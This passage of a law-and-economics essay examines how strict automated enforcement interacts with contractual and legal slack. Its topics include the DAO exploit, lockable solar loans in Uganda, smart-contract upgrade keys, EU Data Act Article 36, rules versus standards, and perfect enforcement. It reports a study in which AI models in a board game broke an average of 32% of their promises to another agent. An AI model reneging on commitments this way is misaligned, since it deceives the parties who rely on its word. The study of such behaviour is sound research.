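But the code had a flaw. When an investor withdrew money, the program sent the payment before reducing the investor's balance. On 17 June, an attacker used a program that responded to each payment by immediately requesting another. Someone with a balance of 100 could withdraw 100 several times, because the balance was still 100 at each request. The attacker withdrew about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million.

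Most people called this theft, but the program had done what its code allowed. Somebody claiming to be the attacker argued in an open letter that the money was a legitimate reward for reading the code carefully.

Another of the fund's rules prevented the attacker from moving the money for about four weeks. In that time, Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the network's software that transferred the ether to a refund account. Most of the network adopted it on 20 July, so investors could get their money back. A minority objected that an agreement a majority could overturn was no better than the institutions it was meant to replace. They kept the old record running, and it survives as a separate currency called Ethereum Classic.

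So even a program without any provision for waiver can be overruled if enough of the people running the network agree, though they rarely do. In November 2017, a user accidentally destroyed code that several hundred digital wallets made by the company Parity depended on, freezing more than 500,000 ether. The owners asked for a similar rescue and didn't get one. Alice would have no chance of persuading the people running the network to intervene over $600.

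### When inflexibility is the point

In *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (2021), the economists Richard Holden and Anup Malani argue that hard-to-change code could let parties credibly promise not to renegotiate, and so protect people who have to invest before they are paid.

In the option game described earlier, the adapted product is worth 22 to the buyer, but the buyer does better by letting the option to buy at 15 lapse and then offering to pay 1. To prevent this, a smart contract would have to rule out any later sale between the buyer and the seller. That is fairly easy if the product is a digital file that only the program can unlock, but if the product is in a warehouse, they can trade without the program.

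The buyer could lodge a deposit of 15 that the program would destroy if the buyer let the option lapse and made a side deal with the seller. Paying 1 in the side deal would then leave the buyer with 22 − 1 − 15 = 6, compared with 7 from using the option, so the buyer would use the option. The program has to destroy the deposit or give it to an outsider, because if the seller received it, the two could agree to return it to the buyer as part of their new deal. Somebody also has to report the side deal to the program, and neither party wants to reveal it.

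A believable promise can cause losses if circumstances change. Suppose demand collapses and the adapted product is now worth only 12 to the buyer, who won't pay 15. Any price below 12 would benefit both sides, but a sale at such a price would destroy the deposit of 15, so the product goes to waste. Holden and Malani's argument is therefore strongest when the seller's investment is the main worry and little else is likely to change, while Sklaroff's objection gets stronger the more circumstances might change.

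### Lockable solar power in Uganda

Some of the best evidence on strict execution comes from an ordinary lender that didn't use a blockchain. *Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2021) studies Fenix International, then the largest supplier of home solar systems in Uganda. Its most popular system powered lamps, a radio and phone chargers. Customers paid for it in small instalments by phone, and if a payment was late, the battery stopped supplying electricity until the next payment arrived.

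The researchers randomly assigned customers who had finished paying for their solar systems to four groups. They offered three of the groups a cash loan of 300,000 shillings ($81) near the start of a school term, when fees were due. The first group was offered the loan on condition that Fenix could lock their solar system again if they missed payments. The second was offered the same loan without the lock. In the third, people accepted the loan with the lock and then learned that Fenix wouldn't use it. The fourth was a control group and received no offer.

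Customers accepted 44% of loan offers with the lock and 51% of offers without it. Borrowers without the lock repaid an average of 62% of what they owed. The lock raised that average by 11 percentage points and the share of borrowers who repaid in full by 19 points.

The surprised borrowers help to explain why. They accepted a loan with the lock but never faced it, so any difference between them and the borrowers who were never offered the lock comes from who accepted the loan. About a third of the improvement came from the lock putting off people who were less likely to repay, and the other two-thirds came from it giving borrowers a reason to pay.

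Gertler and colleagues report in the version published in 2024 that the lock raised the lender's rate of return by 49 percentage points. Loans without the lock lost a great deal of money. Even with it, the worst third of borrowers were unprofitable, although Fenix had relaxed its usual requirements for the experiment.

Families also benefited. An offer of either loan raised a child's chance of being enrolled in school from 88% to 91% and spending on each child's schooling by 26%. A lender that loses money on loans without a lock won't keep offering them, so for many of these families the realistic alternative to strict enforcement was probably no loan. This is some of the clearest evidence against assuming that slack is worth keeping.

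The lock also did harm. The median household that borrowed with it had no power from the system on 50 of the first 200 days. Some of these households may have decided they could manage without electricity for a while. Others had no money, so locking their systems cut off their power without getting the lender paid.

For this reason, a milder lock can be better than the harshest one in the model that Gertler and colleagues use. Suppose 100 households each owe $10, and the electricity is worth $20 to each of them. Fifteen can't pay. With a complete lock, the other 85 pay, but the 15 lose electricity worth $300 in total. A lock that cut the supply by 60% would cost a household $12, still more than the $10 it owes, so the 85 would still pay and the 15 would lose only $180. If the lock cut the supply by 40%, it would cost a household $8, and nobody would have a financial reason to pay.

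Ford has applied for a patent on a system that would turn off car features such as the air conditioning or stereo when a borrower falls behind on payments. The borrower could still drive to work and earn what they owe, unlike with the remote-disabling devices described earlier, which lenders have fitted to more than two million American vehicles.

Fenix's terms were forgiving even though Fenix enforced them automatically. A household that missed a week's payment went without power for that week but kept the system, whereas a traditional lender might have repossessed the system for good. The slack was written into the contract, so the household didn't have to rely on Fenix to overlook a missed payment.

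### Letting people step back in

Designers of smart contracts can also restore flexibility by letting somebody intervene. A pause function lets whoever holds a particular digital key suspend the program, for example to stop withdrawals during an attack. An upgrade key allows bigger changes. Users send requests to a permanent program, which passes them to a second program containing the terms, and the holder of the upgrade key can replace that second program. Alice's rent could then change even though her account looked the same.

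These powers weaken the certainty that made the code attractive, because users now have to trust the person who holds the key and that person's security. In March 2021, an attacker used a stolen key to upgrade the program behind the currency of PAID Network, a blockchain company, and created more than 59 million new units.

Developers can reduce the risk by requiring, say, three out of five people to approve a change. They can also delay upgrades by a few days so that users who dislike the new terms can withdraw their money first. Pausing a contract usually takes effect immediately, because a theft can take only minutes.

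Two parties can share control of a deposit through escrow, an account that holds the money until they agree to release it. Suppose Alice, Bob and an arbitrator each have a key, and any two keys can release the deposit. If Alice and Bob agree, they can forgive a breach or change the deal without involving the arbitrator. If they disagree about a scratch, the arbitrator decides who is right and signs with that person to release the money.

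Escrow can preserve every kind of slack discussed so far, but it brings back some of the expense and unpredictability smart contracts were supposed to remove. The arbitrator costs money and may be slow, mistaken or corrupt. Sklaroff considers dispute resolution on a blockchain "radically uncertain" and no better than going to court. Shared keys also defeat Holden and Malani's purpose, because a buyer and seller who can release the money together can also renegotiate the price. The parties could let only the arbitrator approve changes, and only in an emergency, but then someone has to judge what counts as an emergency.

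EU law already requires a way to stop certain smart contracts. Article 36 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers programs that carry out agreements to share data, so it wouldn't affect Alice's lease. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the requirements as access controls, archives of the code and transactions, consistency with the underlying agreement, and a mechanism for safely terminating or interrupting the program.

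In November 2025, the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft that circulated among the member states in May, kept the deletion. One reason it gave was that a stop mechanism may be incompatible with public blockchains, whose records nobody can alter. That reason seems weaker than it sounds, because developers routinely build pause functions on public blockchains. The draft also stated that terms such as "robustness" had no clear definition, which is a more practical problem for a company trying to comply.

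The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) opposed deleting Article 36 and called for keeping minimum requirements for security and control. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament is expected to settle its own in February 2027. Article 36 remains in force until Parliament and the Council agree on a change.

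### Contracts that AI agents write for themselves

AI agents may soon choose whether to write their agreements in code or ordinary language. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models in a small board game. Two copies of the same model each tried to cross a board of 16 squares, using a chip of the square's colour for each move. One player started with red chips and the other with blue. On 20 of the boards, each needed exactly two chips from the other to finish.

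The players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises. In games without a contract, the models broke 32% of these promises on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 1% to 94%.

In some games, the players could first negotiate a contract in code that listed the squares each would provide chips for, and the program then transferred the chips automatically. In others, the contract was the text of their negotiation, which a separate AI model read before each move to decide whether it covered that move. On the boards where the players needed each other, both finished in 79% of games with coded contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with plain-language contracts.

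Surprisingly, a plain-language contract was worse than none. The separate model was highly accurate, so misreading doesn't seem to explain this. Both kinds of contract were incomplete. They covered about 2.6 squares per game on average, but the players needed four chips from each other in total, so they usually had to make further deals. Players with coded contracts proposed about twice as many of these deals as players with plain-language contracts, who seem to have relied too heavily on what they had already agreed. When players with plain-language contracts turned down a deal, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with coded contracts.

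The coded contracts therefore worked best as a fixed core to which the agents added informal deals, much as Bernstein's cotton merchants adjusted their strict contracts. On boards where only one player needed help, a coded contract also raised that player's average score by 68% without significantly changing the other's.

The experiment doesn't show that strict enforcement beats lenient enforcement, because both kinds of contract took effect automatically. It used older models, such as GPT-4.1, in a game where nothing unexpected could happen. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that coded contracts may do less well in volatile conditions, where the parties can't foresee every outcome.

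In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) go further and propose contracts that AI agents could not break, but they concede that enforcement "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing".

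## Rules and standards: whether AI makes vague terms unnecessary

AI could make some vague terms unnecessary by making precise ones easier to write, but it could also make vague terms more practical by making them easier to interpret. Ordinary code can't judge whether a delivery was "prompt", so parties to a smart contract have to define the word or leave it out. A language model can at least attempt the judgment. People also leave terms open because they haven't agreed on what the terms should require, and easier drafting wouldn't change that.

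### A speed limit and a reasonable speed

A limit of 50 km/h is a rule. Drivers know in advance what it requires, and a camera can check whether they comply. But it forbids 60 on an empty road at dawn and allows 50 in thick fog outside a school. Lawyers call a rule overinclusive when it forbids harmless conduct and underinclusive when it permits harmful conduct.

A duty to "drive reasonably" is a standard. A judge applying it can consider fog or a nearby school. But drivers have to guess what the judge will think, and judges disagree. Some will drive very slowly to be safe, while others will convince themselves that 80 was reasonable.

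Montana used a standard like this in the late 1990s, when it required a "reasonable and prudent" speed on its highways by day, with no numerical speed limit for cars. In one case, an officer ticketed a man for driving at 85 mph but couldn't say what speed would have been legal. The state's Supreme Court struck the law down because it gave drivers too little notice. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that greater computing power weakens this objection, since a standard is less uncertain if people can get a good prediction of how courts will apply it.

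Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, separates two questions that people often confuse: whether lawmakers settle a norm's content before or after people act, and how detailed that content is. A rule can be detailed, with separate limits for rain, school hours and heavy lorries, and a standard can be crude if judges consider only the driver's speed. The 50 km/h limit covers the wrong cases mainly because it is simple, so lawmakers could correct many of its errors by adding detail.

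### When a rule pays for itself

Kaplow's comparison turns mostly on how often people will use the norm. Let *R* be the cost of writing a rule and *r* the cost of applying it once. Let *S* and *s* be the same costs for a standard. Applying a norm includes working out in advance what it requires, as well as judging a case afterwards. After *n* applications, the rule has cost *R* + *rn* and the standard *S* + *sn*, so the rule is cheaper if

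*n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

Suppose a trade association wants its members to pack glass safely. Writing a detailed rule would require tests and meetings costing $100,000, but checking a shipment against it would cost $10. A duty to pack "with reasonable care" would cost $10,000 to agree on and $100 to apply to each shipment. The rule costs $90,000 more to write but saves $90 per shipment, so the savings cover the extra cost after 1,000 shipments.

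AI could move that number in either direction:

| What AI changes | Shipments after which the rule is cheaper |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 |
| Applying the standard costs $15 instead of $100 | 18,000 |
| Writing the rule costs $12,000 instead of $100,000 | About 22 |
| Both of these | 400 |
| All four costs fall by 90% | 1,000 |

Standards become more attractive in the second row because having a model judge reasonable care costs almost as little as having an inspector check a list. Rules become more attractive in the third row because a model does most of the writing. If AI cut every cost by the same proportion, the association would have no reason to change its choice.

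American workplace safety shows how large *R* can be. The federal safety agency, OSHA, writes detailed rules for particular hazards and calls them "standards". In the Wake Forest Law Review, Henson cites research for Congress which found that eleven and a half years commonly passed between the idea for such a rule and its enactment. The statute therefore also includes a true standard, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious injury. AI could speed up the research and drafting, but it would probably do less to shorten the talks with affected people or the court challenges, which account for part of the delay.

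The formula leaves out mistakes, which matter more as the other costs converge. Once a model can apply the packing standard for $15, the rule saves only $5 per shipment. If the rule's mistakes cost $5 more per shipment on average than the standard's, perhaps because it rejects a safe new material, the rule will never pay for itself. If the model judges reasonable care badly, the standard's mistakes cost more, which favors the rule. The choice therefore depends heavily on how accurately models apply standards, which experiments have begun to measure.

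### Instructions for every situation

Casey and Niblett (2017) predict in *The Death of Rules and Standards* that both rules and standards will give way to "micro-directives". Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into a catalogue of simple commands for all possible situations. For example, a driver might see a limit of 43 km/h on the dashboard because it is raining and a nearby school is about to close for the day. The driver would know the limit in advance, as with a rule, and it would suit the conditions, as with a standard.

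*Self-Driving Contracts*, which Casey and Niblett published the same year, applies this idea to private agreements. The parties choose a broad goal, such as maximizing their total profit and splitting it evenly. After they sign, software uses new information to work out what each of them must do. Car insurers already do something similar when they monitor how customers drive and adjust their premiums accordingly. These contracts differ from smart contracts because they automate the terms and leave enforcement to the courts.

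In their main example, a manufacturer can make a desk for $500 and a retailer can sell it for $1,000. The price is $750, so each earns $250. If the manufacturer's cost rises to $800, the software raises the price to $900, and each earns $100. If the cost rises above $1,000, the software cancels production, and the manufacturer pays an amount that leaves the retailer no worse off.

Casey and Niblett conclude that renegotiation and breach would become rare. The firms wouldn't need to renegotiate a price that had already adjusted. Efficient breach would disappear because the contract would already include a price for every efficient choice. A breach would suggest that the party had run out of money or that the software contained an error.

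But expectation damages would lead to the same decisions about which desks to make, as they did when building costs rose in the machine example. At a fixed price of $750, the manufacturer would still deliver a desk that cost $800 to make, but would breach and pay damages if it cost $1,100. The software mainly changes who bears the higher cost, and it spares the firms an argument over the amount of damages. The contract still allows what amounts to breach with compensation, but now treats it as performance.

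Automatic adjustment could also weaken the incentive to invest. Casey and Niblett expect less hold-up, since neither side can reopen the deal. But suppose the manufacturer could reduce its cost from $800 to $700 per desk through extra effort that costs it $60 per desk and that the software can't observe. At a fixed price, the manufacturer would gain $40 per desk. Under the even split, the software would cut the price from $900 to $850. The manufacturer would then save $100, lose $50 in price and spend $60 on effort, leaving it $10 worse off, so it wouldn't make the effort. The retailer would get half the saving without having to threaten the manufacturer. A contract designed to encourage investment would need to divide the gain differently.

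The manufacturer could also lie about its costs. If it convinced the software that a desk cost $900 to make, it would receive $950 instead of $900. Casey and Niblett recognise that parties may manipulate the data or the code, and cite the scandal over Libor, a benchmark interest rate used in many financial contracts. They recommend software from neutral outsiders who keep the code hidden from both sides.

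### Who chooses the goal

A system that generates terms needs a goal, and a careless goal can be worse than a crude rule. Software told only to minimise road accidents would set every speed limit at zero. To get a sensible limit, lawmakers would have to specify how many hours of delay they would accept to prevent an injury, which they can avoid doing when they vote for a limit of 50 km/h.

Private parties have similar trouble stating their wishes as a goal. In a 1921 New York case, a homeowner's contract required pipes made by a company called Reading, but the builder installed equivalent pipes from other makers. The homeowner withheld the last payment, and the court sided with the builder. Software designed to maximise the parties' total gain would probably have allowed the substitution too, unless it had information that the owner cared about the brand.

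Casey and Niblett think owners should have to state unusual preferences at the start, which would stop them from inventing one later to avoid paying. This rule would be harder on owners who discover what they want only when they see the half-built house, as fairly often happens. Casey and Niblett would let courts intervene when a goal turns out to be badly stated, but only on strong proof.

They expect independent companies to supply the software for dealings between large firms, much as arbitrators settle disputes now. They worry more about consumers, because a business that already writes its customers' contracts would probably also supply the program and could hide abusive terms in the code. They argue that courts should pay less attention to whether a particular price looks extreme and more to who supplied the system that set it.

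That seems right, and it limits what "correct reading" can achieve. When a judge interprets "reasonable charges", a neutral person exercises the discretion in the contract, but when a rental company's own software interprets the term, the company does, however faithfully the software follows its instructions.

### Why cheaper drafting won't finish the contract

Parties who didn't want to hand their terms to software could instead use AI to write longer contracts. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025) show in *Contractibility Design* why these contracts might still not cover everything, even if drafting became very cheap.

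In the paper's main application, a buyer hires a contractor whose effort can fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. The buyer doesn't know how productive the contractor is, so it offers a menu of effort levels and payments. It can punish the contractor only if it can prove that the contractor's effort differed from what it promised. This involves front-end costs, which come from defining, before work begins, how one level of effort differs from another, and back-end costs, which come from gathering proof afterwards.

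Corrao and colleagues prove that any front-end cost, however small, makes it best to write a coarse contract, one with a limited number of levels. If the only costs are back-end costs, the best contract generally distinguishes infinitely many levels, even when proof is expensive.

The benefit of extra detail shrinks faster than the cost of writing it. Suppose the buyer keeps dividing each band of effort in two. A band half as wide contains half as many contractors, and their terms are already about twice as close to ideal, so correcting the remaining error is worth only a quarter as much per contractor. The benefit of another split therefore falls to an eighth. The cost falls only to a quarter, because the buyer has to distinguish every level of effort in the top half of the band from every level in the bottom half, and each half is half as wide as before.

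If the first split is worth $80 and costs $10, the figures for splitting a single band develop like this:

| Width of the band | Benefit of splitting it | Cost of splitting it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $80 | $10 |
| Half | $10 | $2.50 |
| A quarter | $1.25 | $0.63 |
| An eighth | $0.16 | $0.16 |
| A sixteenth | $0.02 | $0.04 |

The buyer should stop narrowing the bands when they are about an eighth of their original width. Cheaper drafting would make it worth narrowing them further, but only up to a point.

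With back-end costs, the buyer pays to prove only what contractors actually do, not to define every possibility in advance. In the model, these costs act like an extra cost of production, so the buyer wants less effort, but they don't stop a detailed menu from being worthwhile.

For a simple version of the procurement problem, Corrao and colleagues calculate that the best number of levels is within one of

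1 + *β*² / (12*ακ*),

where *κ* is the front-end cost of distinguishing two levels of effort, *β* measures how quickly extra effort becomes harder for the contractor, and *α* measures how much contractors differ in productivity. If *α* and *β* are both 1 and *κ* is 1/32, the best menu has four levels, including no effort at all. If AI cut *κ* by 90%, the formula would give 27 or 28 levels. The contract would be far more detailed, but it would still treat different amounts of effort alike.

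This formula doesn't include the value of the work to the buyer, which may help explain why some billion-dollar contracts are as coarse as small ones. It also leaves out back-end costs, so better AI monitoring would change how much effort the buyer asks for and what it pays, but not the number of levels. That number would increase only if drafting became cheaper.

Corrao and colleagues cite Europcar's British rental terms for its smallest cars, under which a customer owes nothing for a front-bumper dent shorter than 2 cm, £542 for one between 2 and 5 cm, £694 for one up to 15 cm and £738 for anything longer. Even if a scanner measured every dent to the millimetre, a customer with a 1.5 cm dent would still owe nothing, because the slack is written into the terms and doesn't depend on an employee missing the dent. In their model, the best contract is coarse even though a buyer who can prove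 a breach always punishes it.

The theory explains coarse terms better than vague ones. Europcar's bands are rules with exact boundaries. Corrao and colleagues also apply their result to phrases such as "best efforts" and "good faith", which have no exact boundaries and whose meaning is largely decided by courts after the fact. This is Kaplow's distinction between how detailed a norm is and when someone settles its content. Corrao and colleagues' assumption about costs also seems to fit qualities that are hard to describe, such as careful workmanship, better than lengths that anyone can measure.

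In *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, Rinehart (2025) says language models could make contracts more complete by drafting clauses for unusual cases at almost no cost, but he sees several obstacles. Courts may not accept an AI agent's logs and explanations as proof of breach. American states also forbid anyone but a lawyer to draft legal documents for others, and he suspects that courts would reject a contract negotiated by two agents alone.

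Difficulty of proof is a back-end cost, so according to the theory it shouldn't make contracts coarser unless proof is impossible. The restriction on legal work is more relevant to drafting. It probably matters most for consumers and small businesses using an agent without a lawyer, since companies with legal departments can have their lawyers approve the agent's draft.

### Vagueness on purpose

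Thomas (2023) writes in *Rational Contract Design* that the traditional explanation for vague terms is a trade-off between drafting costs and enforcement costs. If that were the only reason for them, vagueness would have no value of its own, and people would give it up once precision became cheap.

Albert Choi and George Triantis offered another explanation in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (2010), a study of company takeovers. The buyer in a takeover can usually withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse change" before the sale is complete. The parties leave this phrase vague even though they have excellent lawyers and a lot of money at stake. Choi and Triantis argue that the expense of litigating a vague clause can be useful because it discourages weak claims more than strong ones.

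Suppose a lawsuit over the clause would cost the buyer $5 million. If the target's business has collapsed, withdrawing would save the buyer $40 million, and the buyer has a 60% chance of winning. The claim is worth $24 million on average, so the buyer sues. If the target is healthy and the buyer regrets agreeing to pay $20 million too much, the buyer might have a 10% chance of winning. That claim is worth only $2 million on average, so the buyer completes the purchase.

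Now suppose AI reduces the cost of the lawsuit to $1 million. The weak claim becomes profitable, and the seller has to fight it or offer a discount. This benefit of vagueness therefore depends on costly enforcement. Costly enforcement would no longer be needed if courts or AI arbitrators never made mistakes, because the weak claim would then have no chance of winning. The danger from weak claims is greatest if AI makes disputes cheap before it makes their outcomes reliable.

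Vague laws may also be useful to a government that lacks the capacity to enforce them. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, consider what people learn when nobody punishes a violation. A driver who passes a police car at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone and isn't stopped will suspect that the police aren't enforcing the limit. A driver subject only to a duty to drive reasonably can't be sure, because the officer may have thought that 70 was reasonable. People may therefore keep obeying a standard that the state can't enforce. Perfect enforcement would remove this advantage of vague laws, along with the lack of capacity that made it useful.

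Vagueness can also hurt the weaker party. Hoffman, for example, expects firms to write vaguer grounds for refusing claims. Customers would benefit if AI gave them a reliable estimate of what such a clause meant.

### Choices nobody has made yet

Some uncertainty may be unavoidable, even in rules. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H.L.A. Hart discussed a rule banning vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers ordinary cars, but it is less clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of general words "open texture". He argued that it arises because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't fully settled their aims. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but they hadn't considered how much quiet they would give up to let children play.

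AI could help a lot with the first problem. Before the town council voted, an agent could list thousands of things people might bring into a park, from mobility scooters to delivery robots. But the council would still face the second problem of deciding what it wanted in each case. It might make worse decisions in advance than after hearing from the parents and the people trying to read on the benches.

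Casey and Niblett mention that the software could be designed to do what judges would do, so the parties or lawmakers wouldn't have to agree on a precise goal. This could work well for common disputes, where past decisions provide plenty of examples. But nobody has yet ruled on the new cases that worried Hart, and if software settled most disputes, judges would make fewer new decisions for it to follow.

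Sometimes people know they haven't settled a question and sign anyway. In *Varney v. Ditmars* (1916), an architect had promised a draftsman a raise and "a fair share" of his profits for helping him through a difficult period. The draftsman worked overtime for months, lost his job and sued, and a New York court held the promise too vague to enforce. Casey and Niblett say software managing the relationship could have calculated the right share, but it would have needed a principle for dividing the profits, and the two men had never agreed on one. If a drafting agent had raised the issue at the start, they might have settled on 10%, or the draftsman might have learned in time that the architect intended to share very little.

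Postponing a difficult question can be sensible when it may never arise. Suppose the jam maker and the glassworks are about to sign a five-year contract worth $200,000 to them in total, but disagree about who should pay for overtime if demand for jam doubles. Raising the matter now carries a 10% risk of losing the deal, an average loss of $20,000. If they write "a reasonable adjustment" instead, they face a 5% chance that demand doubles and they have a dispute costing $100,000, an average loss of $5,000. Cheaper drafting doesn't change this comparison, because the $20,000 comes from the risk of losing the deal. Cheaper dispute resolution would make the vague term even more attractive.

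Legislators make similar bargains. Two parties may both vote for a law requiring "reasonable" accommodation of disabled workers, each hoping the courts will adopt its view of what is reasonable. Judges then work out the meaning case by case over many years, and the legislature can amend the law if it dislikes the result. If an AI system applied the law to every employer from the first day, whoever configured it would have to decide beforehand what "reasonable" means, a choice the legislators had avoided.

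## Public laws written for partial enforcement

Legislators often set penalties on the assumption that officials will catch only a few offenders. If AI systems caught them all, those penalties would be too high, and people would avoid some acts that do more good than harm. Legislators can fix this fairly easily where the penalty is a fine, but less easily where the rule covers harmless conduct or the penalty is a criminal record. Strict laws with loose enforcement also have a serious drawback, because they let officials choose who gets leniency.

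### Why a fine can be ten times the harm

Suppose each van that stops in a bus lane costs other people a total of $50 in delays, and traffic wardens catch one van in ten. A $50 fine would then cost drivers only $5 per stop on average, and many would block the lane to save themselves a short walk.

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard analysis of this problem in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He treated offenders as people who weigh what they gain from an offence against the punishment they expect, which depends on both the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught. In the simplest version of his model, offenders bear the harm they cause if

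fine = harm / chance of detection.

For the bus lane, the fine is $50 / 0.1 = $500, so a driver pays $50 per stop on average. The city could achieve the same by catching every van and charging $50, but it would need far more wardens, whereas raising a fine costs almost nothing. When detection is expensive, it is cheaper to set a high fine and employ few wardens.

If cameras catch every van, this reason for the high fine no longer applies. The table shows how two drivers would respond, one who gains $20 from stopping in the lane and one who gains $200.

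| Vans caught | Fine | Average cost per stop | Driver who gains $20 | Driver who gains $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | $5 | Stops | Stops |
| 10% | $500 | $50 | Goes elsewhere | Stops |
| 100% | $500 | $500 | Goes elsewhere | Goes elsewhere |
| 100% | $50 | $50 | Goes elsewhere | Stops |

If the city installs cameras and leaves the fine at $500, the fine is ten times the $50 harm to bus passengers. A plumber hurrying to a flooded basement would gain $200 from stopping illegally, but now parks several streets away to avoid the fine. That saves the passengers $50 and costs the plumber $200, a net loss of $150. If the city cut the fine to $50, the plumber would stop and pay it, avoiding that loss.

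The low, certain fine improves on the old system, in which one driver in ten paid $500 and the other nine paid nothing for doing the same thing. The $500 fine also weakly deterred drivers who couldn't pay it, since someone with only $200 to lose faced an average cost of $20, well below the harm.

This reasoning applies better to parking than to assault. Few people think that an attacker's enjoyment should count in favour of an attack, so deterring too many assaults isn't a worry. But Hartzog, Conti and colleagues argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that lawmakers probably drafted many laws assuming that enforcement would take a lot of resources. Those laws could produce bad results if enforcement came to require almost no resources.

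### What a smaller fine leaves unrepaired

Suppose vans are banned from the bus lane all night, even though the last bus runs at midnight. A baker who unloads there at 3 a.m. harms nobody, but if stopping there saved her only $30, she would unload elsewhere to avoid a guaranteed $50 fine.

A low chance of detection wouldn't have helped her by itself. With a $500 fine and wardens who caught one van in ten at any hour, her average cost would also have been $50. She could unload there only because the wardens went home at midnight or ignored her. The useful slack came from officials choosing which violations to pursue. To replace it, the city would have to end the ban at midnight and think of the other harmless cases, the same difficulty anyone faces when turning a standard into detailed rules.

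Prison is harder to scale down than a fine. Suppose 1,000 people a year commit a certain theft, the police catch 100 of them, and each spends a year in prison. If the police caught all 1,000, judges could keep the average punishment per thief the same by sentencing each to about five weeks. The total time in prison would not change, but 1,000 people would have criminal records instead of 100.

Employers may reject someone with a record whether the sentence was five weeks or a year. If a record costs a person $20,000 in lost earnings, full detection raises that part of the expected punishment from $2,000 to $20,000, even if the judge imposes no sentence. Full detection would presumably deter many thieves, so there would be fewer than 1,000 new records, but those who stole anyway would suffer more than the legislature intended.

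Convictions for minor offences may also lead to more crime. In *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (2023), Agan, Doleac and Harvey studied people in the Boston area who faced minor, nonviolent charges. Chance largely determined whether a strict or a lenient prosecutor handled each case. Defendants in borderline cases who escaped prosecution were much less likely to face a new criminal complaint over the next two years. This is a good argument for some of prosecutors' current leniency. If every offence were detected, a legislature could preserve that leniency by replacing criminal charges with civil fines, but it would have to do so deliberately.

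### Would legislators soften the law?

Several legal scholars have predicted that fuller enforcement would prompt a political response. *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* (Re 2016) quotes Eugene Volokh, who expected city halls to react if cameras caught large numbers of ordinary speeders. Jane Bambauer similarly argued that legislators would reconsider a bad law once a senator's daughter was as likely to get caught as anyone else.

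Re doubts it, and explains why by imagining a 2031 speech by a designer of "the Watcher", a machine that can report the perpetrator of virtually every crime. At first it looks only for terrorism and the worst violent crimes. Then some financiers escape with people's retirement savings, and the public asks why nobody used the machine to stop them. People accused of minor crimes ask it to clear their names. Before long it reports almost every offence and publishes the offenders' names.

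The publicity makes reform harder. People whom the machine has publicly identified as drug users have little credibility when they ask for softer drug laws, and the well-connected ones seek mercy for themselves instead. Daily lists of offenders alarm everyone else. Offending then falls because detection is so likely, the authorities can punish most of the remaining offenders, and penalties stay about as harsh as before.

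Legislators also find new uses for the machine by creating minor "warning sign" offences that tend to come before serious ones, such as moving ammunition more than a mile without registering the trip. Some propose making it a crime not to brush one's teeth twice a day. The Supreme Court eventually limits the machine to laws that serve a substantial public interest.

In Re's story, offenders can still receive mercy, but from judges and juries rather than prosecutors. Prosecutors can no longer drop a case quietly, because everyone knows what the machine reported. Judges and juries have little left to decide about guilt, so they spend their time on whether the offender deserves leniency. Re stresses that the story is fiction, and it can show which pressures would exist but not how strong they would be.

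Browne, Gazze and colleagues used smart water meters in Fresno, California, to catch households that broke rules on watering their gardens (*Man vs. Machine*, 2023). Automated enforcement raised the share of households that the city punished from 0.1% to 14% and reduced violations by 17%. Complaints rose more than tenfold, and the city abandoned the system.

In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, Van Doren introduces that study with the highway near his home in Maryland, where the limit is 55 mph and he thinks anyone who obeyed it would risk being hit from behind. He suggests calling strict laws with limited enforcement "optimal hypocrisy", since the law on the books satisfies the activists who demanded it. If that is why a law exists, its supporters may resist changes to its text, and the easiest response to accurate detection is to switch the detection off.

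### Judgment, disobedience and tyranny

Hartzog and colleagues say law enforcement should deliberately keep some inefficiency. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and argue that whoever automates one stage should preserve human involvement or delay in another. If cameras detect speeding, for example, a person might review the images before a ticket goes out.

One reason is that unusual cases will always arise. A driver may speed to get an injured passenger to the hospital. A man under a restraining order may have only one route home, over a bridge inside the area he must avoid. Sensors also miss things that a police officer would notice. Hartzog and colleagues imagine a car that slides through a stop sign on snow but records a proper stop because its wheels had stopped turning.

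People can still present their excuses after the machine has reported them. The law already recognises necessity as a defence to many crimes, and Re's juries would have plenty of time to hear it. But if contesting a $50 ticket takes half a day, the driver with the injured passenger will probably pay it, much as Alice gave up her claim against Bob once his program had taken the money. Human review before punishment avoids this, provided the reviewers think for themselves, but Hartzog and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect a fault.

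This is a good argument for human judgment but a poor one for inefficiency in general, because delay and missed cases help a drunk driver as much as a driver on the way to hospital.

Disobedience can also change the law. Hartzog and colleagues worry that perfect enforcement would make protest like Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's impossible. Detection alone wouldn't have stopped King, who broke laws in public and went to jail to draw attention to injustice. A system that physically prevented violations would have been a bigger obstacle.

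Quiet disobedience is more vulnerable to perfect enforcement. Gay couples lived together for decades in American states that banned sodomy. By the time the Supreme Court struck down the last of those laws in 2003, many Americans had changed their minds about homosexuality, partly because they knew gay people. If the police had detected every violation, far fewer couples could have lived together.

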